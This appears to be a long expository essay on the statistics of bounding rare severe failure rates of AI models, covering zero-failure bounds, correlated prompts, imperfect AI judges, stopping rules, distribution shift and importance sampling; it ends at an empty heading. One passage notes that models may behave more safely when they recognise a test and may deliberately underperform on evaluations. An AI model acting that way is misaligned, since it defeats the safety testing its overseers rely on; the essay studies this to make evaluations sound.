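In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars must travel to show that they are safe. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

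If self-driving cars have fatal crashes at a rate 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test needs 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing the improvement and 11 billion for an 80% chance. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. They treat the human rate as exactly known, so the real requirements are higher. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles as recently as 1994.

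*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and two from industry used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism applies to the 11 billion miles but not to the 275 million, which come from the exact binomial formula. The formula behind the 11 billion also computes the standard error at the new cars' rate, as a Wald test does. Using the human rate for the significance cut-off raises the answer to about 13 billion. The difference is modest with about a hundred expected deaths, but a developer who used the same formula for rarer failures could badly underestimate the number of trials needed. For a model that fails at half of a 0.1% threshold, the formula gives 12,370 trials for an 80% chance of passing. With that many trials, the exact test passes the model only 58% of the time.

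A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on an engineering mailing list, argues that the question is unrealistic because nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence before it drives. Analysts should instead ask, on this view, how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is a fair criticism of treating 275 million miles as the only route to approval, but a company that wants its driving record alone to support its claim still needs just as many miles.

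By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had nearly covered that distance, driving 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. They would support RAND's claim only after a few million more miles, and only if none of their crashes had been fatal. Waymo (2026), a June analysis of the first 220 million miles, counts serious injuries as well as deaths and uses a more relevant benchmark, human drivers in the same areas. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than those drivers would have had.

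The result for a single city is much weaker. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes figures for Atlanta, where Waymo had no such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none 30% of the time, and the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.5 times the human rate.

Broader measures need less data. Kalra and Paddock's requirement falls from 275 million miles for deaths to 3.9 million for reported injuries. An AI developer can likewise get a tighter relative bound by counting milder failures along with severe ones, but the bound then applies to the whole class and gives little information about how often the most severe failures occur.

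### From a failure rate to failures per day

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often people use the model. About 3 million clean trials would support a bound of one in a million. For a service with a billion uses a day, that bound allows up to a thousand severe failures a day on average. The bound from the running example's 2,000 clean trials allows up to 1.5 million a day. The true number could be far lower or even zero, but the test alone cannot show this.

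To support a claim that a model averages at most m failures in M uses, a developer needs about 3M/m trials without a failure. If the model is used a billion times a day, supporting a claim of at most one failure a day on average would take about 3 billion such trials.

The threshold also depends on the unit of use. Butler and Finelli's flight-control program handles ten inputs a second, so a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights means fewer than three failures in a thousand trillion inputs. An AI agent that takes a thousand steps per task, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of a severe failure, would fail on about one task in a thousand.

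Aviation shows how a requirement can start from the number of failures that people will tolerate. The usual limit for civil aircraft is one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. The risk adds up across a fleet, even though this limit seems excessive for any one flight. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a system just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure is for one system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

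## Do the bounds survive dependent trials, grading errors and unrepresentative prompts?

Every bound so far assumes independent trials, correct grading and prompts drawn from the population named in the claim. If any of these assumptions is false, an exact test can mislead as badly as a Wald test, and switching to another test will not fix the problem.

### One hundred prompts, thirty responses each

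Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts, samples 30 responses to each and sees no severe failures. If all 3,000 responses are independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.10%. But if each prompt either always produces a failure or never does, the repeated samples add no information, so the developer has only 100 trials and the bound is 2.95%.

The developer cannot tell which bound is right because this record contains no failures. A model that fails on 0.1% of responses to every prompt would have a clean record in 5% of such tests, and so would a model that always fails on 2.95% of prompts and never on the others. A few failures would help to tell them apart, because the first model would fail on scattered responses and the second would fail 30 times in a row on the same prompt.

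The right bound also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 100 prompts and the model generates each response separately, 0.10% is correct even if some prompts are more dangerous than others. Dependence becomes a problem when the developer generalises to other prompts, because the 30 responses to one prompt share whatever makes it dangerous or harmless.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same prompts many times and treats each response as an independent trial. Repeated sampling is useful because models with similar scores after a few samples per prompt can have quite different failure rates after many. Broadwater acknowledges that the uncertainty estimates may be optimistic if responses are correlated, for example because they share serving conditions. The number of prompts is a bigger limitation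 for claims about a wider population. The main comparison used about 90, and if the prompt alone determined whether a response failed, observing no failures on 90 prompts would give a bound of 3.3% however many times each was sampled.

A developer who can collect 3,000 responses will therefore usually learn more from 3,000 different prompts than from repeating a smaller set. Even different prompts may not be independent. Kaur points out that benchmark authors often generate prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrases, so a model that handles one prompt safely will probably handle similar ones safely too.

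### Between full independence and none

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if responses to the same prompt are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With m responses per prompt, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives an effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1 and m is 30, the design effect is 3.9, and 3,000 responses provide as much information as about 769 independent ones.

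Kaur warns that this is an approximation for variances and recommends the beta-binomial model instead. In that model, each prompt has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that all m responses to a prompt are clean is the product of

(b + i)/(a + b + i), for i from 0 to m − 1.

The upper bound is the average rate at which the probability of 100 clean prompts falls to 5%. The table compares the two approaches.

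| Correlation, ρ | Design effect | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 1.3 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 1.5% | 0.75% |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 30 | 2.95% | 2.95% |

The effective sample size understates the evidence in the middle of the table. When responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated, repeats do little to improve an estimate of the average failure rate. They are better at revealing whether a prompt ever fails, which is all that matters when no failures have been observed.

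Both methods need a value for ρ, and the usual ways of estimating it don't work when there are no failures. Cluster-robust standard errors, a common correction for grouped questions, add a term for each pair of responses in the same group. In the formula as Bowyer and colleagues write it, each term is the product of the two responses' differences from the overall average. If every outcome is zero, all these differences are zero, so the corrected standard error is zero, like the Wald standard error.

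Korn–Graubard intervals, proposed in 1998, put an effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula. Anglin gives this size as p̂(1 − p̂) divided by the estimated variance of p̂. With no failures, both quantities are zero, so the effective sample size is undefined. If a program then uses the original sample size of 3,000, it will report a bound of 0.10%, as though the responses were independent.

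Anglin applied this effective sample size to other intervals and found that it works well when there are many errors. She simulated a text classifier that was wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.1 between texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, an adjusted interval covered the true rate 93.0% of the time, and a further correction for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. Those samples contained about 60 errors on average, enough to estimate the correlation.

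Bowyer and colleagues tested much stronger clustering, with an average correlation of about 0.6. With small samples, neither the ordinary standard error nor the cluster-robust one gave correct coverage. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model gave correct coverage at every sample size. Again, they drew the simulated models from that method's prior distribution.

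Because that prior covers the correlation as well as the failure rate, the method gives a bound even when no failures are observed. For 100 prompts with 30 failure-free responses each, the one-sided 95% bound is about 1.7%. Treating the responses as independent would give 0.10%, and most of the difference comes from the prior's assumption that strong correlation is likely. A developer who assumed weak correlation would get a much lower bound from the same data.

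The developer can better estimate ρ from a previous model's failures on the same prompts, or from milder failures by the current model. Without such evidence, the developer can count each prompt as one trial and report a bound of 2.95%. This bound holds whatever the correlation, because a prompt is at least as likely to produce at least one failure in 30 responses as in one.

Anthropic's Claude 2 results show how much a failure rate can depend on whether prompts or responses are counted. Of 328 prompts, 4 produced at least one harmful response, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. Each prompt had five responses, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, an observed rate of 0.24% to 1.22%. For one of the four prompts, Anthropic's model card mentions harmful behaviour in about half of the responses, which suggests strong correlation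 between responses to the same prompt. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result with an exact count of both failures and trials. None of the documents reported a correlation.

### When an AI judge does the grading

People cannot read every transcript in a large test, so developers often use an AI judge, usually another language model, to decide which outputs are failures. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. Real failures make up a fraction p of all outputs and acceptable ones make up 1 − p, so

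flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p).

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it will flag 0.09% + 1.00%, or about 1.1%, of trials. That is about eleven times the true failure rate, and 92% of the flags are false alarms.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, which uses an AI judge to estimate how much of what users see breaks the rules. When violations make up 0.1% of views, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Misses affect the flag rate much less, because they can occur only among the few views that break the rules. Pinterest therefore tunes its judge mainly to avoid false positives.

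Statisticians have corrected disease surveys for such errors since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published a formula that solves the equation above for p:

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f).

But the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below f. In the example, 2,000 trials would produce about 22 flags on average, and any count below 20 gives a negative estimate, which happens in about a third of tests. With 15 flags, the estimate is −0.28%.

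*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the estimate's large-sample distribution, which leads to a Wald interval. That interval has the same faults near zero as the uncorrected one. With 15 flags and known error rates, its one-sided upper bound is 0.08%, below the true rate of 0.1%. With 13 flags, even the upper bound is negative.

Testers rarely know s and f, so they estimate them from a calibration set, a smaller collection of outputs that people have also graded. Suppose the judge catches 90 of 100 known failures, flags none of 1,000 acceptable outputs, and then flags nothing in the 2,000-trial test. The estimated failure rate and the basic formula's standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width, even though the judge missed one in ten of the known failures.

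*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding a few invented outcomes to the test and calibration counts. In this example, the resulting two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 0.26%. The method's coverage was close to 95% in the paper's simulations, but those used a judge that was wrong on 10% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The simulations also varied the true accuracy in steps of five percentage points, so the lowest failure rate above zero was 5%.

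The same paper calculates when an AI judge is worth using. A tester with a fixed number of human labels can use them to calibrate the judge or to estimate the failure rate directly. If the judge is 99% accurate on both failures and acceptable outputs, direct human grading gives a more precise estimate whenever the failure rate is below about 1%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be about 99.9% accurate to do better, even if it graded an unlimited number of outputs. Human grading alone is demanding too, since a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 transcripts with no failures.

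Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, go directly to the threshold claim. They test whether the flag rate is below

f + (s − f) × p0,

which is the flag rate of a model exactly at the threshold. With the error rates above, a threshold of 0.1% becomes 1.09%. The test then lowers its cut-off to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. In their main illustration, the threshold is 25% and people grade 100 outputs, which will normally include many failures.

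The calibration step is much harder for severe failures. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 90% of random samples of 100 outputs contain no failures, so they can't be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity. A tester can add known failures, but if there are only five and the judge catches them all, the formula uses a sensitivity of 100%, even though the exact lower bound is 55%. A model whose failure rate is nearly twice the threshold could therefore appear to be below it.

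### Human review finds false alarms but not misses

Many developers ask people to check every flagged output. If the reviewers are accurate, this removes the false alarms, and the rate of confirmed failures is s × p, where s is the share of failures the judge catches and p is the true failure rate. The upper bound on p is the ordinary bound divided by s. For a test of 2,000 trials with no confirmed failures, the bound rises from 0.15% to 0.17% if the judge catches 90% of failures, to 0.30% if it catches half and to 0.75% if it catches a fifth.

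That last figure is realistic for some systems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a sensitivity of roughly 20% for an AI judge that checked conversations with transaction agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That conclusion is right if nobody knows the judge's sensitivity. If the tester can show that it is at least 20%, a long record without flags still puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though the limit is five times as high as it would be with a perfect judge.

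To measure the judge's sensitivity, testers need known failures to test it on. Looking for missed failures among the outputs it passed is slow. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the sensitivity is 90%, only about one in 10,000 passed outputs is a failure, so a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

Checking evaluators with planted failures takes less work. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) describe 21 AI evaluators that check the output of MagicSchool's classroom tools. Only 24 of 4,002 flags were correct before the team revised the evaluators, and 43 of 88 were correct afterwards. To check that the revised evaluators could still detect serious problems, the team wrote 570 obvious failures, and the evaluators caught all of them.

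Each evaluator graded only 12 to 79 of these cases, so its sensitivity remains uncertain. Rohlfs and colleagues report exact lower limits on sensitivity of 73.5% for an evaluator that detected all 12 cases and 95.4% for one that detected all 79, each with a 2.5% chance of error. A developer can combine either limit with a 97.5% upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures to bound the true failure rate with 95% confidence. After 2,000 trials with no confirmed failures, that bound is 0.25% with the first evaluator and 0.19% with the second.

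Those limits apply to obvious, invented failures. Rohlfs and colleagues say the test does not estimate how many real failures the evaluators catch. The detection rates for invented and real failures could differ greatly, because some evaluators flag a failure only if all their repeated runs, up to five, agree. If each run caught 90% of subtle failures and the misses were independent, all five would catch a given failure only 59% of the time.

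Other judges err towards missing failures even without such a rule. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect human rights, three of the four AI judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading some responses, and a disproportionate share of these were violations. Dropping ungraded outputs may therefore remove failures from the count, so a cautious tester treats each ungraded output as a failure until a person has read it.

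Human reviewers make mistakes too. At Pinterest, the majority view of three reviewers matched expert decisions more closely than a single reviewer's view did. For a claim about very rare failures, a second review of a few disputed transcripts can change the bound considerably.

### Can one calibration serve several models?

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate still works if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test set. A tester can therefore deliberately collect known severe failures for calibration. However, the method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in both sets.

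Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this assumption can fail even between two models answering the same questions. The study measured how well judges distinguished right from wrong answers using s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model but 0.09 on answers from another. Researchers who used the same calibration for both models could confidently conclude that the less accurate model was the better one.

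The same could happen when a developer improves a model's safety. If training removes the obvious failures, the remaining ones may be harder to recognise, and the judge's sensitivity measured on the previous version would overstate its sensitivity on the new one. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model separately, but this requires examples of failures from the new model, which a developer won't have if its tests found none.

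An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the AI judge's average score and corrects it using the average difference between human and AI grades on a small sample. Arawjo recommends this for AI evaluations, with at least 15 human labels. But if a model fails 0.1% of the time, 15 randomly chosen outputs include no failures 98.5% of the time, so the people labeling them will almost never find a failure the judge missed. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that a related method, which uses machine predictions to choose what people label, had coverage far below the stated level on a dataset of rare events.

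*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate by maximum likelihood while keeping the judge's error rates within stated limits, so those rates don't have to be known exactly. The estimate still depends on the limits, and the lowest plausible sensitivity matters most for a safety claim.

### Testing until a clean run appears

A developer can count failures correctly and still mislead by choosing which part of the record to report. Repeating or extending a test until it passes, as in the earlier examples, raises the chance of a false claim above 5%, and so does waiting for a clean run. If a developer accepts any 2,995 clean trials in a row and ignores everything before them, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 20% chance of passing within 5,990 trials. With no limit on the number of trials, it passes after 19,000 on average.

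A Bayesian analysis does not depend on when the developer decided to stop, provided it counts every trial, including the failures before the clean run. Some people overlook this condition when they conclude that stopping rules are harmless.

Developers who want to check results continuously can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. It compares the threshold with a lower rate chosen in advance, such as 0.01% for a threshold of 0.1%. The test's likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true rate is at or above the threshold, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the developer looks.

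A model with no failures reaches 20 after 3,327 trials, compared with 2,995 under a fixed plan. With one failure, it takes about 5,900 trials instead of 4,740. The extra trials are needed to allow stopping at any time.

### Searching many categories

Large safety tests often report results by type of harm and language. Sixteen policies and seven languages make 112 combinations, or cells. Suppose each cell has n clean trials and the developer reports a bound of 3/n for every one. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the true rate in every cell were just above 3/n, between five and six cells would be clean by chance on average, and the chance of at least one false bound would be 99.7%.

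For 95% confidence that all 112 bounds are correct, the developer can divide the 5% error rate among them. Each bound then has a 0.045% chance of error, and the bound for a clean cell is

ln(112/0.05)/n, or about 7.7/n.

Bringing that down to 0.1% takes 7,711 trials per cell instead of 2,995, or about 864,000 in all.

This correction is unnecessary for one kind of claim. If the developer promises beforehand to say "every cell is below 0.1%" only when all 112 pass the ordinary 5% test, the chance of a false claim is still at most 5%. The claim is false only if at least one cell is at or above 0.1%, and that cell would pass at most 5% of the time. But a model with failure rates far below the threshold can easily fail this test. If the true rate in each cell were 0.001%, a hundredth of the threshold, there would be only a 3.5% chance of all 112 cells completing 2,995 trials each without a failure.

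Developers who test several versions of a model face the same problem. If ten versions all fail at exactly the threshold rate and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes the 5% test. A developer who releases the version with the fewest failures should test it again on new prompts before quoting a bound.

### From test prompts to real use

Even a perfect test gives a bound that applies only to the population its prompts are drawn from. Suppose a model always fails in one language, which accounts for 0.01% of the test population but half of users' requests. A 2,000-trial test would find no failures 82% of the time. The developer would then report an upper bound of 0.15%, although the model fails on at least half of users' requests.

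Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption linking the test to deployment, a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Measurements suggest that test prompts do differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, by both shared vocabulary and a neural measure of meaning.

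Those real queries mostly represent ordinary use. Kaur acknowledges that an attack benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still resemble what attackers do. We can't check this against a large public collection of real attacks, because none exists. A model that refuses a request as the benchmark words it may also still answer the same request in the past tense, in another language or in code, and published attacks have exploited all of these.

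A linking assumption has to put numbers on such differences. One way is to state that no kind of prompt is more than R times as common in real use as in the test, except for a share u of real use that the test does not cover. In the worst case, the model fails on all of that uncovered share, so

failure rate in use ≤ R × failure rate in the test + u.

If R is 10 and the test covers all kinds of use, a bound of 0.15% becomes 1.5%. If the test leaves out 1% of use, no number of clean trials can support a claim of "below 1%" without other evidence about the omitted use.

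After release, a developer can instead draw trials at random from real traffic, as Dobi and colleagues do each day at Pinterest. This removes the difference between test and use for the period sampled, but new users, new attacks or product changes can reintroduce that difference.

The assumption must also cover the model's behaviour. A model may act more safely when it detects that it is being tested, and Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they recognise. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of test prompts, whether or not they are dangerous, and never fails on those. The test then shows only a fraction 1 − r of the failures that would occur in use, so the developer must divide the bound by 1 − r. If the model recognises every test prompt, the test gives no bound. A test with no failures gives no information about r, because a safe model and a model that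 recognises the test can produce the same results.

These adjustments compound. The 2,000 clean trials gave a bound of 0.15%. Suppose that the judge catches 90% of failures and the model recognises half of the test prompts as tests. Suppose also that 0.1% of prompts in use are of kinds missing from the test, and that no other kind is more than three times as common in use as in the test. The bound on the failure rate in use is then 0.15%/0.9/0.5 × 3 + 0.1%, or about 1.1%, so the developer can no longer claim a rate below 1%.

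## Can a rare failure rate be estimated without waiting for failures?

A developer normally needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below one in 100,000. Several research groups have tried to reduce this number by making failures more common during the test and then correcting for the change. This can greatly reduce the work of estimating a failure rate, but an upper bound is harder to establish this way because the tester must also rule out failures that the altered test cannot produce.

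### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester replaces the original sampler, which draws trials from the population in the claim, with an altered one that produces failures more often. The tester may change the mix of prompts or the model that answers them, and then weights each outcome by its probability under the original sampler divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose a certain harmful response has a probability of one in 10 million under the original sampler and one in 1,000 under the altered one. It turns up 10,000 times too often, so its weight is 0.0001. The estimated failure rate is

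(sum of the weights of the observed failures) / n,

where n is the number of trials. If the altered sampler can produce every possible failure, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated tests.

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 100,000, the altered sampler fails 10% of the time and every failure has a weight of 0.0001. A test of 1,000 trials then produces about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000, or 0.001%. If q is the altered sampler's failure rate, the standard error as a share of the estimate is

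√((1 − q)/(qn)),

which is 9.5% here. Direct sampling follows the same formula with q equal to 0.00001, so it would need about 11 million trials to be as precise.

When all the weights are equal, the tester can also calculate an exact bound. With 100 failures in 1,000 trials, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the altered sampler's failure rate is 11.7%. Multiplying this by the weight, 0.0001, gives an upper bound of about one in 85,000 on the original rate. This assumes that every possible failure has a weight of 0.0001 or less, including kinds the tester has never seen.

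### Failures that the altered sampler misses

Now suppose the altered sampler can produce only half of the failures, such as those in English but not those in other languages. It still fails on 10% of trials, but the failures it can produce have a total original probability of one in 200,000, so their weights are 0.00005. The estimate is 0.0005%, half the true rate, and the relative standard error is still 9.5%. The 95% Wald interval runs from about 0.0004% to 0.0006%, which excludes the true rate of 0.001%, and the error can't be detected from the data.

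If the altered sampler finds no failures, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the Wald interval again has no width.

A common safeguard is to draw some trials from the original sampler. If these make up 10% of the test, the mixture can produce every failure that the original can, and no weight exceeds 10. The estimate is then unbiased, but this helps little in a short test. Of 1,000 trials, about 100 come from the original sampler, and the chance that any of them shows one of the missing failures is 0.05%. In nearly every test, the estimate is still half the true rate. In the rare exception, a single failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1%, a thousand times the true rate, which offsets the usual underestimates when averaged over many tests.

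A cap on the weights gives a valid upper bound. If no possible failure has a weight above W, the true rate is at most W times the altered sampler's failure rate, so n trials without a failure give a bound of about 3W/n. In the mixture, W is 10 and the bound is 30/n, ten times higher than the 3/n from direct sampling. Without further assumptions, no other mixture can give a bound below 3/n, because the weights of all possible outcomes, harmless ones included, average 1 under the altered sampler, which means the largest is at least 1. To get a lower bound than 3/n from n trials without a failure, the tester needs reason to believe that all possible failures have weights below 1.

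### Uneven weights

Even if the altered sampler can produce every failure, it may produce some too rarely. Suppose half of the true rate of 0.001% comes from failures that the altered sampler produces on 10% of trials, with weights of 0.00005. The other half comes from failures that it produces on only 0.05% of trials, with weights of 0.01.

A test of 1,000 trials has a 61% chance of missing the second kind of failure. When it does, the estimate is about half the true rate, with a relative standard error of about 9.5%. If one such failure appears, the estimate rises to 0.0015% and the standard error to 0.001%. The 95% interval contains the true rate in only about 39% of tests, even though each test has about 100 failures.

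A common diagnostic is the effective number of failures, which is the square of the sum of their weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. With 100 light failures and one heavy one, it is 2.2. If the heavy failure doesn't appear in the sample, the effective number is 100, so the estimate looks more reliable even though it is wrong.

### Harmful responses to one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. The researchers sampled from a copy of the model altered to give harmful responses more often, then reweighted the results. They tested five open-weight models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

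Sampling one response per prompt can miss many prompts that a model sometimes answers harmfully. In a direct sampling test, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave one response to each, but responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 responses to each.

With 1,000 samples per prompt, the importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison tests point estimates, not the coverage of any interval. It also leaves out every prompt for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful response, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The method is therefore untested on the prompts where failures are rarest. For these prompts, direct sampling can show only that the rate is below about 0.03%.

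For one request, the estimated probability was five in a trillion for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Neither figure is an upper bound, because a thousand samples from an altered model can miss more likely failures. Rewording the same request raised the estimates to 0.15% and 14%, respectively. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in wording often shifted the probability by several orders of magnitude.

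They also used the single-prompt estimates to forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. If a share F of prompts have a failure probability below some limit, the chance that n new prompts all stay below it is F^n. They estimated F from 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the rest well. But estimating F by simple counting brings back the boundary problem, because if no tested prompt exceeds the limit, the estimate of F is 100% and the forecast risk is zero for any number of new prompts.

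### Wrong answers across a set of prompts

Kim and colleagues altered the mix of prompts instead of the model, and their method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 prompts from each. They counted a failure when the majority vote among several attempts gave a wrong answer. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

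The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with random prompts, records which names and numbers appear in the failures, and samples those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixes in the original distribution to cap the weights and calculates a weighted estimate of the failure rate.

The saving depends on this concentration. The 156-fold figure is for Gemini on one template with 16 attempts per vote. With four attempts, the saving on the same template was only about 6%, because more of the errors were random. Most savings were more than twofold. The paper's title refers to "five nines", which means a failure rate of 0.001%, but the lowest rate the method estimated from observed failures was 0.017%.

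Kim and colleagues checked their intervals more thoroughly than the other studies. They calculated 99% normal-theory intervals from 100 repeated samples and compared them with a reference rate from a billion simulated direct trials. They counted a saving only if at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference rate. This is good evidence that the intervals can work, but intervals with 95% coverage would also pass the check 12% of the time. Kim and colleagues also report the best results from many settings, and a tester with a new model has no reference rate to check against.

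When a model had no failures on a template, the researchers replaced the normal approximation with an exact binomial limit of 0.00053%, based on a million trials. However, those trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 prompts. If each prompt's stored answers count as one independent trial, the limit is ten times higher, about 0.005%.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Importance sampling needs a sampler that already produces failures often. Splitting methods instead approach the failure in stages. As Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, this turns the small probability into a product of larger ones. For example, a rate of one in 100,000 can be split into five stages, with 10% of samples surviving each. With 1,000 independent samples per stage, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 21%. That takes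 5,000 samples, while direct sampling would need about 2.2 million for the same precision.

The tester needs a score that shows how close a sample is to failure. If severe failures arise without warning, the early stages discard the samples that would have led to them. If no sample survives a stage, the estimate is zero.

Parulekar and Liu studied very small models and estimated how often inputs from a given distribution lead to a particular next word or word fragment, at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance samplers that searched through possible inputs often found no example of the rarest events and returned zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method searches the model's internal activations instead, but it relies on a fitted distribution of those activations, and any mismatch can bias the result. When they penalised underestimates heavily, a rival method that tended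 to overestimate did better, and a safety tester has good reason to prefer such a method.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give extremely long responses. On the open-weight models, they also looked for repetitive responses. At each stage, splitting keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses and makes small random changes to them. It produced estimates from as few as 200 trials. The prompts came from an artificial distribution defined by another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

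### Copying promising responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the responses to one prompt. The original model writes the responses, but the tester pauses it at intervals and copies the partial responses that seem most likely to become harmful.

Suppose the tester starts with 1,000 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. The tester replaces these ten with 500 copies and cuts the other 990 down to 500. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 2% of the copies become harmful, the ten failures have a total weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 0.02%. At that rate, a direct sample of 1,000 responses would average 0.2 failures. Copying does not reduce the uncertainty from the initial sample, which could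 easily have had five or fifteen promising responses instead of ten.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester groups the partial responses, and that it is approximately normal in large samples, but the grouping determines how much the estimate varies. In one test, a very small model, TinyStories-33M, continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early on, was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling. By the same calculation, their version of Angell and colleagues' method was about 0.6 times as efficient as direct sampling.

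Even the best version was imprecise. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples, its estimates averaged 0.0013% with a standard deviation of 0.0020%. The reference rate was also uncertain. It came from about a million direct samples with only 13 toxic continuations, which gives a 95% interval of 0.0007% to 0.0021%. The comparison therefore cannot show which method has the least bias.

A tuned sampler can easily miss failures. For one category of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, direct sampling gave a failure rate of 0.25%, but a rival method that learns where to concentrate its samples estimated 0% in all five runs of 1,024 samples. If the true rate was 0.25%, the chance of direct sampling finding no failures in five runs of that size would be about three in a million.

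In the other, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. Two methods with samplers tuned to the narrower definition gave estimates of only about 40% of the new rate. Three of the four weighted-ensemble versions came within about 2% of it, because they sampled from the original model throughout. A developer who tunes a sampler to known kinds of severe failure may likewise miss new kinds.

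### Lower bounds that are certain

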